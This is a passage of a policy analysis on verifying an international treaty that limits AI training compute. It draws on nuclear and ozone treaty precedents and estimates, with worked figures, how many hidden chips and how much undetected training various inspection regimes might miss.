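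| Challenge inspection | Day 22 | A short-notice visit to any part of either site that the state has not opened |
| Penalties | After day 22 | More frequent inspections first, then loss of access to other members' markets |

Even this schedule could be too slow. The power mismatch came from a 90-day average, and the unexplained chips at the largest site could reach the limit in 114 days. If they had started when the measurement did, the treaty body would have 24 days left and would finish its challenge inspection two days before they reached the limit. If the new building were full of H100s working on the same run, the two sites together would have reached the limit in about 43 days, before the first quarterly average was available. Weekly meter readings would cost little more and give the treaty body several weeks of warning.

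Baker and colleagues also suggest a precautionary pause in extreme cases, where the state turns off some or all of its declared clusters during the investigation. This stops a violation on those chips but not on chips at an undeclared site. At $2 per chip-hour, shutting down the example state's largest site for 22 days would cost about $106 million, so a treaty would probably need to specify who pays if the state turns out to have complied. They propose partial penalties when the evidence remains inconclusive, so that a state cannot build up a large violation from several small, deniable ones.

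### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May it declared its nuclear material, including a small amount of plutonium that it said it had extracted in a single campaign in 1990 from fuel used in an experimental reactor at Yongbyon.

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste left over from extracting it. The mix of isotopes, or forms of an element, in such samples depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor. By July the samples contradicted the declaration in two ways, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel, and it did not match the waste, although both had supposedly come from the same extraction run. The waste indicated that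 North Korea had extracted undeclared plutonium, but not whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

According to an IAEA statement, errors in such reports are common and closer investigation usually clears them up. The agency therefore first sought clarification. It took more samples, asked for operating records and asked to visit two sites that seemed connected with nuclear waste. In September North Korea allowed brief visits. One site turned out to have nothing to do with nuclear work. At the other, inspectors saw only what looked like a one-story building under military control. They later learned that it had an underground level.

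The United States also gave the agency satellite images of two undeclared structures of a type usually used to store nuclear waste. According to the United Nations, North Korea had tried to disguise their purpose by planting trees and using other camouflage. If inspectors had been able to analyze waste there, they could have estimated much more accurately how much plutonium the country had extracted.

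Talks in Vienna and Pyongyang failed to resolve the differences. North Korea refused access because the sites were military and the agency was relying on information from a third party. The agency replied that a military site was not exempt if there was reason to think it relevant, and that it could not ignore the other information because its own samples had cast doubt on the declaration. The reply would have been much weaker without the samples, which suggests that an AI treaty body should try to find a mismatch through its own measurements before it relies on one member's intelligence.

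On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection, which lets the agency go beyond routine sites when a state's information is inadequate. The agency's board backed him on 25 February and gave North Korea a month to respond. On 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though its obligations continued during a three-month notice period. On 1 April, almost 11 months after the declaration, the board found that North Korea had violated its inspection agreement and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. It reported both findings to the UN Security Council.

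The IAEA board found that North Korea had refused access its agreement required, and that was enough to refer the case. The evidence did not establish that North Korea had diverted plutonium, and the board did not find that it had. An AI treaty could likewise make refusing access a violation in itself, so that a state that kept inspectors out would face consequences even if nobody could prove a prohibited run.

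The agency lost evidence because of the delay. In May 1994 North Korea was unloading fuel rods from the reactor, and inspectors wanted to set aside selected rods to measure later so they could reconstruct the reactor's history. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quoted Blix's warning that this chance would be lost "within days". A computing site would lose its evidence in a similar way if the operator overwrote its logs or wiped its chips' memory. The treaty body should therefore ask the state to preserve the records first, before asking anything that would reveal what it suspects.

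### Whether a refusal is evidence of guilt

The argument for presuming guilt when a state refuses an inspection, as nuclear inspectors can, is that violators would otherwise always refuse. A complying state can usually clear itself by letting inspectors in, so a state that refuses probably has something to lose from an inspection.

Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq is the strongest counterexample. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of a security service that protected him and had hidden the weapons programs. The United States was then supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that he was protecting himself rather than any weapons. Some intelligence analysts had offered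 the same explanation, but senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

The officials had some reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had concealed weapons programs for years, but they gave too much weight to a refusal at those sites. The right weight depends on how often complying states would refuse at the same kind of site. Suppose 90% of violators refuse. If only 10% of complying states would refuse access to an ordinary commercial data center, a refusal there multiplies the odds of a violation by 9 and raises the example state's probability of violation from 62% to 94%. If 45% of complying states would refuse at a site that also serves the military, a refusal there only doubles the odds and raises the probability to 77%, which is below the 80% threshold for sanctions.

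Inspectors can make a refusal more informative by offering access that a complying state should be able to accept. They might send staff from a neutral country, agree to view files without copying them, or count servers from behind a screen. Rejecting every reasonable alternative is much stronger evidence of a violation than rejecting a single intrusive visit.

### What inspections expose to a rival

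Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that a rival could use the information to attack or out-arm it. These requirements often conflict, and the conflict is worst when the activity is small, quick or easy to confuse with civilian work, and when other secrets are kept at the same place.

A large AI cluster raises both problems. Daley notes that the same chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programs. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data passes between them. A rival could use those facts to estimate how quickly the state can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work.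 Even a series of simple compliance reports could reveal how often a company runs experiments. The rival could also store the data and analyze it years later with better AI systems.

Daley describes a feedback loop that could follow. A state that fears spying provides less data, which leaves inspectors less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the treaty cite that uncertainty to demand more intrusive monitoring, and the state's fear of spying grows. Better analysis may not break the loop, because the methods that help detect a prohibited run also help extract secrets.

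The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eased the same conflict with a narrower measurement. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", but decided they could not accept such visits to their own sites, and the final treaty gave inspectors limited access. At one missile factory, the United States proposed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could have hidden some violations under this arrangement, but both sides considered the remaining risk acceptable.

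Daley recommends designing AI monitoring in a similar way, so that the inspected state can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that has measured and reduced such leakage in six limited verification tasks, but notes that nobody has shown this can be done for a whole treaty against a hostile state. In the example state, inspectors could ask whether the new building contains more than 1,000 AI chips before asking what kind they are. An answer of "no", confirmed by a visit, would settle most of the question and reveal almost nothing about the state's other computing.

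### Three inspections or seven

The number of intrusive visits a treaty should allow is only partly a technical question. Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect many underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious locations.

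*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the early American figure of 20 inspections a year was based on sampling 20% of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. If one of them were a secret test and inspectors chose at random, three inspections would have a 3% chance of finding it and seven would have a 7% chance. If the Soviet Union carried out five tests in a year, the chance of finding at least one would be 14% with three inspections, 31% with seven and 68% with 20. In practice, inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious events, so the real chances would have been higher.

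The two sides came close to agreeing on how many inspections to allow. The Americans reduced their demand to between eight and ten and, in February 1963, to seven, while President Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. A misunderstanding made agreement harder. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes informal conversations in 1962, held without an interpreter, between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. The Soviets came away believing the United States would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, only two of which had to be in areas with few earthquakes.

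Both governments also cared about what inspectors would see besides test sites. President Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to open Soviet society to outside observers. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In July 1963 he withdrew his offer of inspections. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater but allowed them underground, which removed the need for inspections.

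Daley concludes that both three and seven were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same argument if it allowed each party a fixed number of challenge inspections a year. They could at least calculate how much each extra visit would raise the chance of catching a violation, as in the example above, and compare that with the confidential information the visit would expose.

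### CFC-11, 2018 to 2019

The Montreal Protocol required countries to stop producing CFC-11, an ozone-destroying chemical used in insulating foam, by 2010. Governments had reported almost no new production since 2006, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Major Climate Win* (2021). But in 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that global emissions had risen. Axios' *Abrupt turnaround* (2021) puts them at about 59,000 metric tons a year in 2014 to 2016, roughly 25% above the average for 2002 to 2012.

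Rising global emissions of CFC-11 did not prove that anyone was breaking the rules, because old foam also leaks the gas, and they did not show where it came from. A second team used weather models and measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the wind sometimes brings air from China, to trace the pollution to its source. According to Nature Asia, the team reported in May 2019 that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 metric tons a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces, and that new, unreported production was the probable cause.

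That accounted for between 41% and 64% of the global increase, which Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* gives as 11,000 to 17,000 metric tons a year. The source of the rest remained uncertain. The study also could not identify the industry responsible. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that the Environmental Investigation Agency and the *New York Times* had already reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using the chemical. It also notes that the Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal plants. The air measurements and the factory reports came from separate sources, so each strengthened the other.

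Treaty members called for action, and China announced new inspections and stricter enforcement. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 metric tons a year, about 10,000 below the 2014 to 2017 average, according to Science News. Global emissions fell 26% from 2018 to 2019. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* quotes Montzka as saying the treaty appeared to have passed the test.

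China could attribute the emissions to private companies and show that it had dealt with them, without having to admit that its government had broken the treaty. The other members could check the result by measuring the air, without entering a factory. An AI treaty body should give the same option to a host state whose cloud provider may have deceived it, as long as the evidence allows that explanation. If the Chinese government had ordered the violation, closing a few plants might only have moved production elsewhere, possibly too far away for the measurements in South Korea and Japan to detect. Members of the emissions treaty have since moved to extend air measurements to more regions.

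## How much prohibited training could still go unseen

Every check on a declaration has a margin of error, and training that stays within all the margins is not flagged. Governments deciding whether to rely on a treaty need to know how much training that could be. An analyst can estimate it from the number of chips that might escape the checks and how much computing they could do before anyone found them.

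### Published estimates of hidden chips

The few published estimates all rest partly on judgment. A researcher on MIRI's technical governance team expects inspectors to find the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones, but guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. The researcher concedes that nobody knows the true number. The researcher also assumes that governments fear advanced AI enough to accept fairly invasive checks, so the guess is probably too low for a treaty with weaker inspections.

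In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group estimates inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest.

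Based on its modeling, the group estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That is an 80% range, and it assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently.

Alexander's 1.5% is close to the top of this range, but he also applies it to China's own chips, while the model's percentages are shares of the world total. For a country with a tenth of the world's AI computing, 1.4% of the world total is 14% of its own stock. If the example state's million H100-equivalents were a tenth of the world's, the modeled range would be 10,000 to 140,000 hidden chips. An analyst who took 1.5% of the state's declaration would get 15,000.

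Current public records leave much larger gaps. Of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data, 4.5 million had no named owner, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. About 1.1 million of those were listed under China as a whole, and the other 3.4 million under smaller companies or unknown owners. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 systems built from public data, estimates that it captured 10% to 20% of all AI supercomputers. Most of these gaps exist because owners have no duty to report, and a treaty would close many of them by requiring declarations. The figures therefore show how much an inspector would have to learn at the start, but they are of little help in estimating how much would stay hidden afterwards.

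### Six months of hidden computing

A state with hidden chips could run them for longer than the 90 days assumed so far. At 40% utilization, one H100 performs about 6.2×10^21 FLOP in six months. The table applies this figure to four sizes of hidden stock spanning the MIRI researcher's range, assuming 1.4 kW per chip.

| Hidden H100s | Power | FLOP in six months | Multiple of a 10^24 limit | Multiple of a 10^25 limit | Multiple of a 10^26 limit |
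|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 6×10^25 | 62 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| 50,000 | 70 MW | 3×10^26 | 310 | 31 | 3.1 |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 6×10^26 | 620 | 62 | 6.2 |
| 500,000 | 700 MW | 3×10^27 | 3,100 | 310 | 31 |

A violator would need almost ten months to reach the example treaty's limit of 10^26 FLOP at the bottom of the range, but only six days at the top. The MIRI guess is therefore too wide to show whether hidden chips could break such a treaty. MIRI's own proposed limit of 10^24 could be broken quickly at either end of the range, because even 10,000 chips would pass it in three days.

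Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second in an 8-bit format, and training in that format would double every total. The totals hold only if all the chips work together efficiently in one run. Chips at separate sites with slow connections would achieve less.

A hidden run matters most if it would produce a model more capable than those already in use. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would break the example treaty, but several companies have already trained models at that scale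 openly.

The largest runs have probably grown well beyond Grok-3's. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the computing used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If the largest run used 10^26 FLOP in February 2025 and that trend held, the largest would have reached about 1.3×10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. This is a rough projection, since developers seldom publish their training totals. Completing a run of 1.3×10^27 FLOP in six months would take about 210,000 H100s.

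### The example state's total

The example state could do prohibited training on chips that are missing from its declaration, or on declared chips whose work inspectors cannot fully account for. Inspectors can reliably detect missing chips from the chip ledger only if more than about 315,000 are missing. If inspectors can account for 95% of the chip-hours at the declared sites, the other 5% is equivalent to 50,000 chips running full time. Together these make about 365,000 chips, which could perform 2.3×10^27 FLOP in six months.

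That total is an upper limit. At that amount, the checks meet the 95% standard used for nuclear material, and a smaller violation could still set off an alarm.

Satellite images and insiders lower the ceiling, because a violator has to escape them as well as the ledger. Suppose that images followed by a visit have a 60% chance of exposing an undeclared program, and that whistleblowers, interviews and foreign intelligence together have a 50% chance. If the two are unrelated, both miss the program 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. The ledger then has to catch only 75% of violations for the combined chance to reach 95%:

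1 − 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.95.

The ledger's alarm stays at 1.645 standard errors to keep false alarms at 5%. For a 75% chance of detection, the hidden stock has to exceed the alarm level by 0.674 standard errors, instead of the previous 1.645. The smallest reliably detectable stock therefore falls from 3.29 to 2.32 standard errors, or from 315,000 to 222,000 chips. The same method gives the other rows of the table. The improved ledger has location checks, factory audits and inspectors present when chips are scrapped.

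| Checks in place | Undeclared chips | Declared chips not accounted for | Total | FLOP in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger alone | 315,000 | 50,000 | 365,000 | 2.3×10^27 |
| Ledger, satellite images and insiders | 222,000 | 50,000 | 272,000 | 1.7×10^27 |
| Improved ledger | 107,000 | 50,000 | 157,000 | 9.8×10^26 |
| Improved ledger, satellite images and insiders | 75,000 | 50,000 | 125,000 | 7.8×10^26 |
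| The same, with a 2% error at declared sites | 75,000 | 20,000 | 95,000 | 5.9×10^26 |

All the checks together cut the ceiling by about three-quarters. Improving the ledger lowers it more than adding satellites and insiders does, even though those two together have an 80% chance of detecting a program. They would need about a 90% chance to halve the improved ledger's ceiling of 107,000 chips. The 80% is also generous for smaller programs, since one with 75,000 chips draws about a third as much power as one with 222,000 and probably has fewer staff who could talk.

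Even perfect chip tracking would not remove the error at declared sites, where 50,000 chips doing unaccounted work could perform 3×10^26 FLOP in six months, three times the limit. The 5% margin also assumes that inspectors can recognize training recorded as permitted work, and the true margin could be much larger where they can't.

Adding the two columns overstates the risk somewhat, because a state that used both routes to the full would face both sets of checks. But the signals may be less independent than the calculation assumes. For example, an exile group and a foreign intelligence agency may learn of a site from the same source. Three unrelated signals, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would also together flag a complying state about 14% of the time.

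With the improved ledger, the figures in the undeclared chips column fall within the AI Futures Project's range of 10,000 to 140,000 for a state of this size. This is weak confirmation, because the example's errors are assumed and the project's range comes from a model. Still, it suggests that planners can reasonably assume tens of thousands of hidden chips in a state with a million, and that a promise to find all but a few hundred would be unrealistic.

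### Training spread over many sites

Training spread over many small sites weakens every check that depends on a site's size. Rahman therefore proposes that governments require owners to register clusters by their chips' total memory as well as their speed. A model has to fit in memory while it trains, so a rule based on speed alone can miss hardware that is useful for training. He also recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and using forensic accounting to trace spending on hardware.

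These countermeasures do not depend on finding a large building. Baker and colleagues include large decentralized collections of chips in the subgoal that covers hidden clusters, so a treaty body that searched only for big data centers would meet at most half of that subgoal. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of detection methods would make it "highly unlikely" that such an operation stayed secret. The paper defends MIRI's own draft treaty, which depends on that conclusion, and nobody has tested the combination against a government.

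In the example, if satellite images had no chance of exposing a scattered program and insiders still had a 50% chance, the improved ledger would have to catch 90% of violations by itself. The ceiling on undeclared chips would rise from 75,000 to about 95,000, and the total from 125,000 to 145,000. That increase of a sixth is fairly small because the ledger counts chips wherever they are. With the unimproved ledger, losing the satellite images' contribution would raise the ceiling on undeclared chips by about 58,000. Scattered training therefore strengthens the case for tracking chips from the factory.

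### Which limits the checks could enforce

Treaty negotiators can use the limit on training to work out how much error the checks can have. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 16,000 H100s over six months, so if that were the limit, the checks would have to miss fewer than 16,000 H100s in total.

| Limit (FLOP) | H100s needed for six months | Share of the example state's declared chips |
|---|---|---|
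| 10^24 | 160 | 0.016% |
| 10^25 | 1,600 | 0.16% |
| 10^26 | 16,000 | 1.6% |
| 10^27 | 160,000 | 16% |

In the example, the ceiling on unaccounted-for chips is 125,000 with the improved ledger, or 95,000 with better accounting at declared sites. By the 95% standard, the checks could therefore enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP over six months. They could not enforce 10^26, and to enforce 10^24 they would have to account for all but 160 of a million chips. A violator with a full year would need only half as many chips, so 125,000 would be enough to exceed even the 10^27 limit.

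Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by dividing enforcement into three problems: preventing prohibited use of monitored chips, ensuring that new chips are monitored, and finding existing chips that owners have hidden. For each problem, they look for the "enforcement breaking point", the limit below which a policy stops working. The search for hidden chips fails first as the limit is lowered, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check. They argue that the other two problems remain solvable at lower limits, since inspectors monitor each chip individually and governments could halt chip production in the worst case.

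The paper's optimistic conclusion about monitored chips depends on a strict regime in which every chip sits in a monitored facility, inspectors are on site at first, and the facility shuts down if doubts remain. The paper also considers only technical feasibility, not commercial or legal objections. A state that depends on its data centers would resist a shutdown, so the example allows a 5% error.

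Checks that can't enforce a limit may still deter a state from breaking it. Suppose the example state hid only the 16,000 chips needed for a run at the limit over six months. The improved ledger would flag it about 12% of the time. If insiders had a 50% chance of exposing the program, the combined chance would be about 56%:

1 − 0.88 × 0.50 = 0.56.

Ignoring false alarms, a penalty of about 1.8 times the gain from cheating would then be enough under the earlier deterrence rule. But a small program would probably have fewer witnesses. If insiders had a 10% chance of exposing it, the combined chance of detection would be about 21%, and the penalty would have to be nearly five times the gain.

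A low limit may also be worth having even if inspectors can't enforce it exactly, because governments can set it far below the size at which a training run becomes dangerous. If danger began at 10^27 FLOP and the treaty banned runs above 10^24, a state that secretly reached 6×10^26 would have exceeded the limit 600 times over without reaching the dangerous level. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows where that level is, and that uncertainty makes the extra margin useful. But a government that accepts this argument should not tell its public that the treaty prevents every run above 10^24, because the checks can show only that hidden training probably stays below about 10^27.

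### How the hidden total changes over time

The numbers so far apply to a single moment under a treaty. Over several years, better algorithms make hidden chips more useful, but the chips also wear out and inspectors gain control of new production.

Algorithmic progress has the largest effect. If the number of operations needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, as in the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, then after three years a hidden stock of chips could train models as if it were 27 times larger. A margin between 6×10^26 FLOP of hidden training and a dangerous level of 10^27 would disappear in about six months. A treaty could slow the trend by restricting research, but the effect on a secret project is uncertain.

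Wear, by contrast, reduces hidden training capacity. The MIRI researcher expects unmonitored chips to burn out over time but knows of no good estimate of how fast. The table shows the effective training capacity of a hidden stock after three years, relative to the start, for two assumed rates of loss. A loss of 20% a year corresponds roughly to an average life of five years.

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Chips lost at 5% a year | Chips lost at 20% a year |
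|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 23 times the start | 14 times the start |
| 1.5-fold | 2.9 times | 1.7 times |
| None | 0.86 times | 0.51 times |

Hidden chips do not wear out fast enough to offset the recent pace of algorithmic progress, since two-thirds of them would have to fail every year to cancel a threefold annual gain. Wear would matter only if research slowed a great deal. If 20% of the chips failed each year, for example, that loss would cancel a 25% annual improvement in algorithms.

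People disagree about how much chip controls would slow research. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers who can publish freely will probably find an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Another participant estimated, without giving evidence, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing. By contrast, the MIRI researcher cites early findings that about two-thirds of the innovations studied used less computing power than 16 H100s provide. But many ideas need testing at large scale before developers can rely on them, and a secret project would have to run those tests on its hidden chips. The group says its plan includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress.

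More efficient chips would make prohibited training harder to detect, but a treaty can largely control this effect. Scher and Thiergart put the improvement in chips' performance per watt at about 1.6-fold a year. After three years, the power needed for a 90-day run at the example limit would fall from 45 MW to about 11 MW, close to the size below which satellite images become unreliable. Only new chips bring this gain, so if inspectors track every chip from the factory, the hidden stock stays as inefficient as it was when the treaty began.

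For the same reason, Koopmanschap and Barten note that a treaty that controls new chip production requires only one search for hidden chips, when it takes effect. They consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. Such a factory would become more practical as violations required less computing, though it would still be easier to find than the data center it supplied. A state that already makes its own chips, as China does, has less need for a secret factory if it can divert chips from a declared one.

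Growth in the lawful fleet increases the amount of computing that could go unseen. If the example state's declared stock grows by 5% a quarter, it reaches about 1.8 million H100-equivalents after three years. A 5% error at declared sites would then amount to 90,000 chips, up from 50,000. Over the same period, a hidden stock of 75,000 chips that lost 20% a year would shrink to about 38,000. Declared sites would by then account for most of the unseen computing, so the treaty body should shift effort from searching for hidden sites to checking the work at known ones. Some participants in the Plan A discussion would also limit the supply of chips, which would slow this growth.

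A hidden program also faces a new risk of exposure every month it continues. If the risk were 20% a quarter, the program would have a 64% chance of surviving six months but only a 7% chance of surviving three years. Most of this risk comes from insiders and foreign intelligence, because people change jobs and fall out with their employers. The ledger contributes less, because checking it again repeats the same errors unless analysts obtain new data.

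### How long other governments would have to respond

An undetected program matters less if it needs years to become dangerous. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects a project using the missed 1.5% of chips to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, mainly because it would have so little computing power. In the scenario, the world has roughly 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and the secret project has about 500,000. The estimate also depends on algorithms improving slowly, because the project could copy any efficient method that became public.

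A state that redirected its whole national program would move much faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers, the weaker of which starts six months behind. At the start of the pause, the weaker power would need 12 months of secret work to reach the stronger one's frozen level. Because chips keep accumulating, this catch-up time falls to 5.74 months after two years, even though the capability gap stays the same. In the model, each side keeps to the deal only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than that side gains from cooperating. This condition fails in month 18.9 of the pause, when the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months.

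In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. If both sides do verified safety research during the pause, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. These figures come from an illustrative scenario in which computing power doubles every six months. The example state's fleet grows 5% a quarter and would take about three and a half years to double, so its rivals' response time would shrink more slowly. The model also leaves out the risk that inspections expose military secrets, which would raise the cost of monitoring.

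If a mismatch appears only in a 90-day average and the treaty body then needs 22 days to complete a challenge inspection, other governments learn of the violation after 112 days, or about 3.7 months. That would leave them more than eight months to act if the response time is 12 months, and about two months if it is 5.74 months. Weekly meter readings would remove most of the 90-day delay at a declared site, but they would not help with a site that inspectors had never found.
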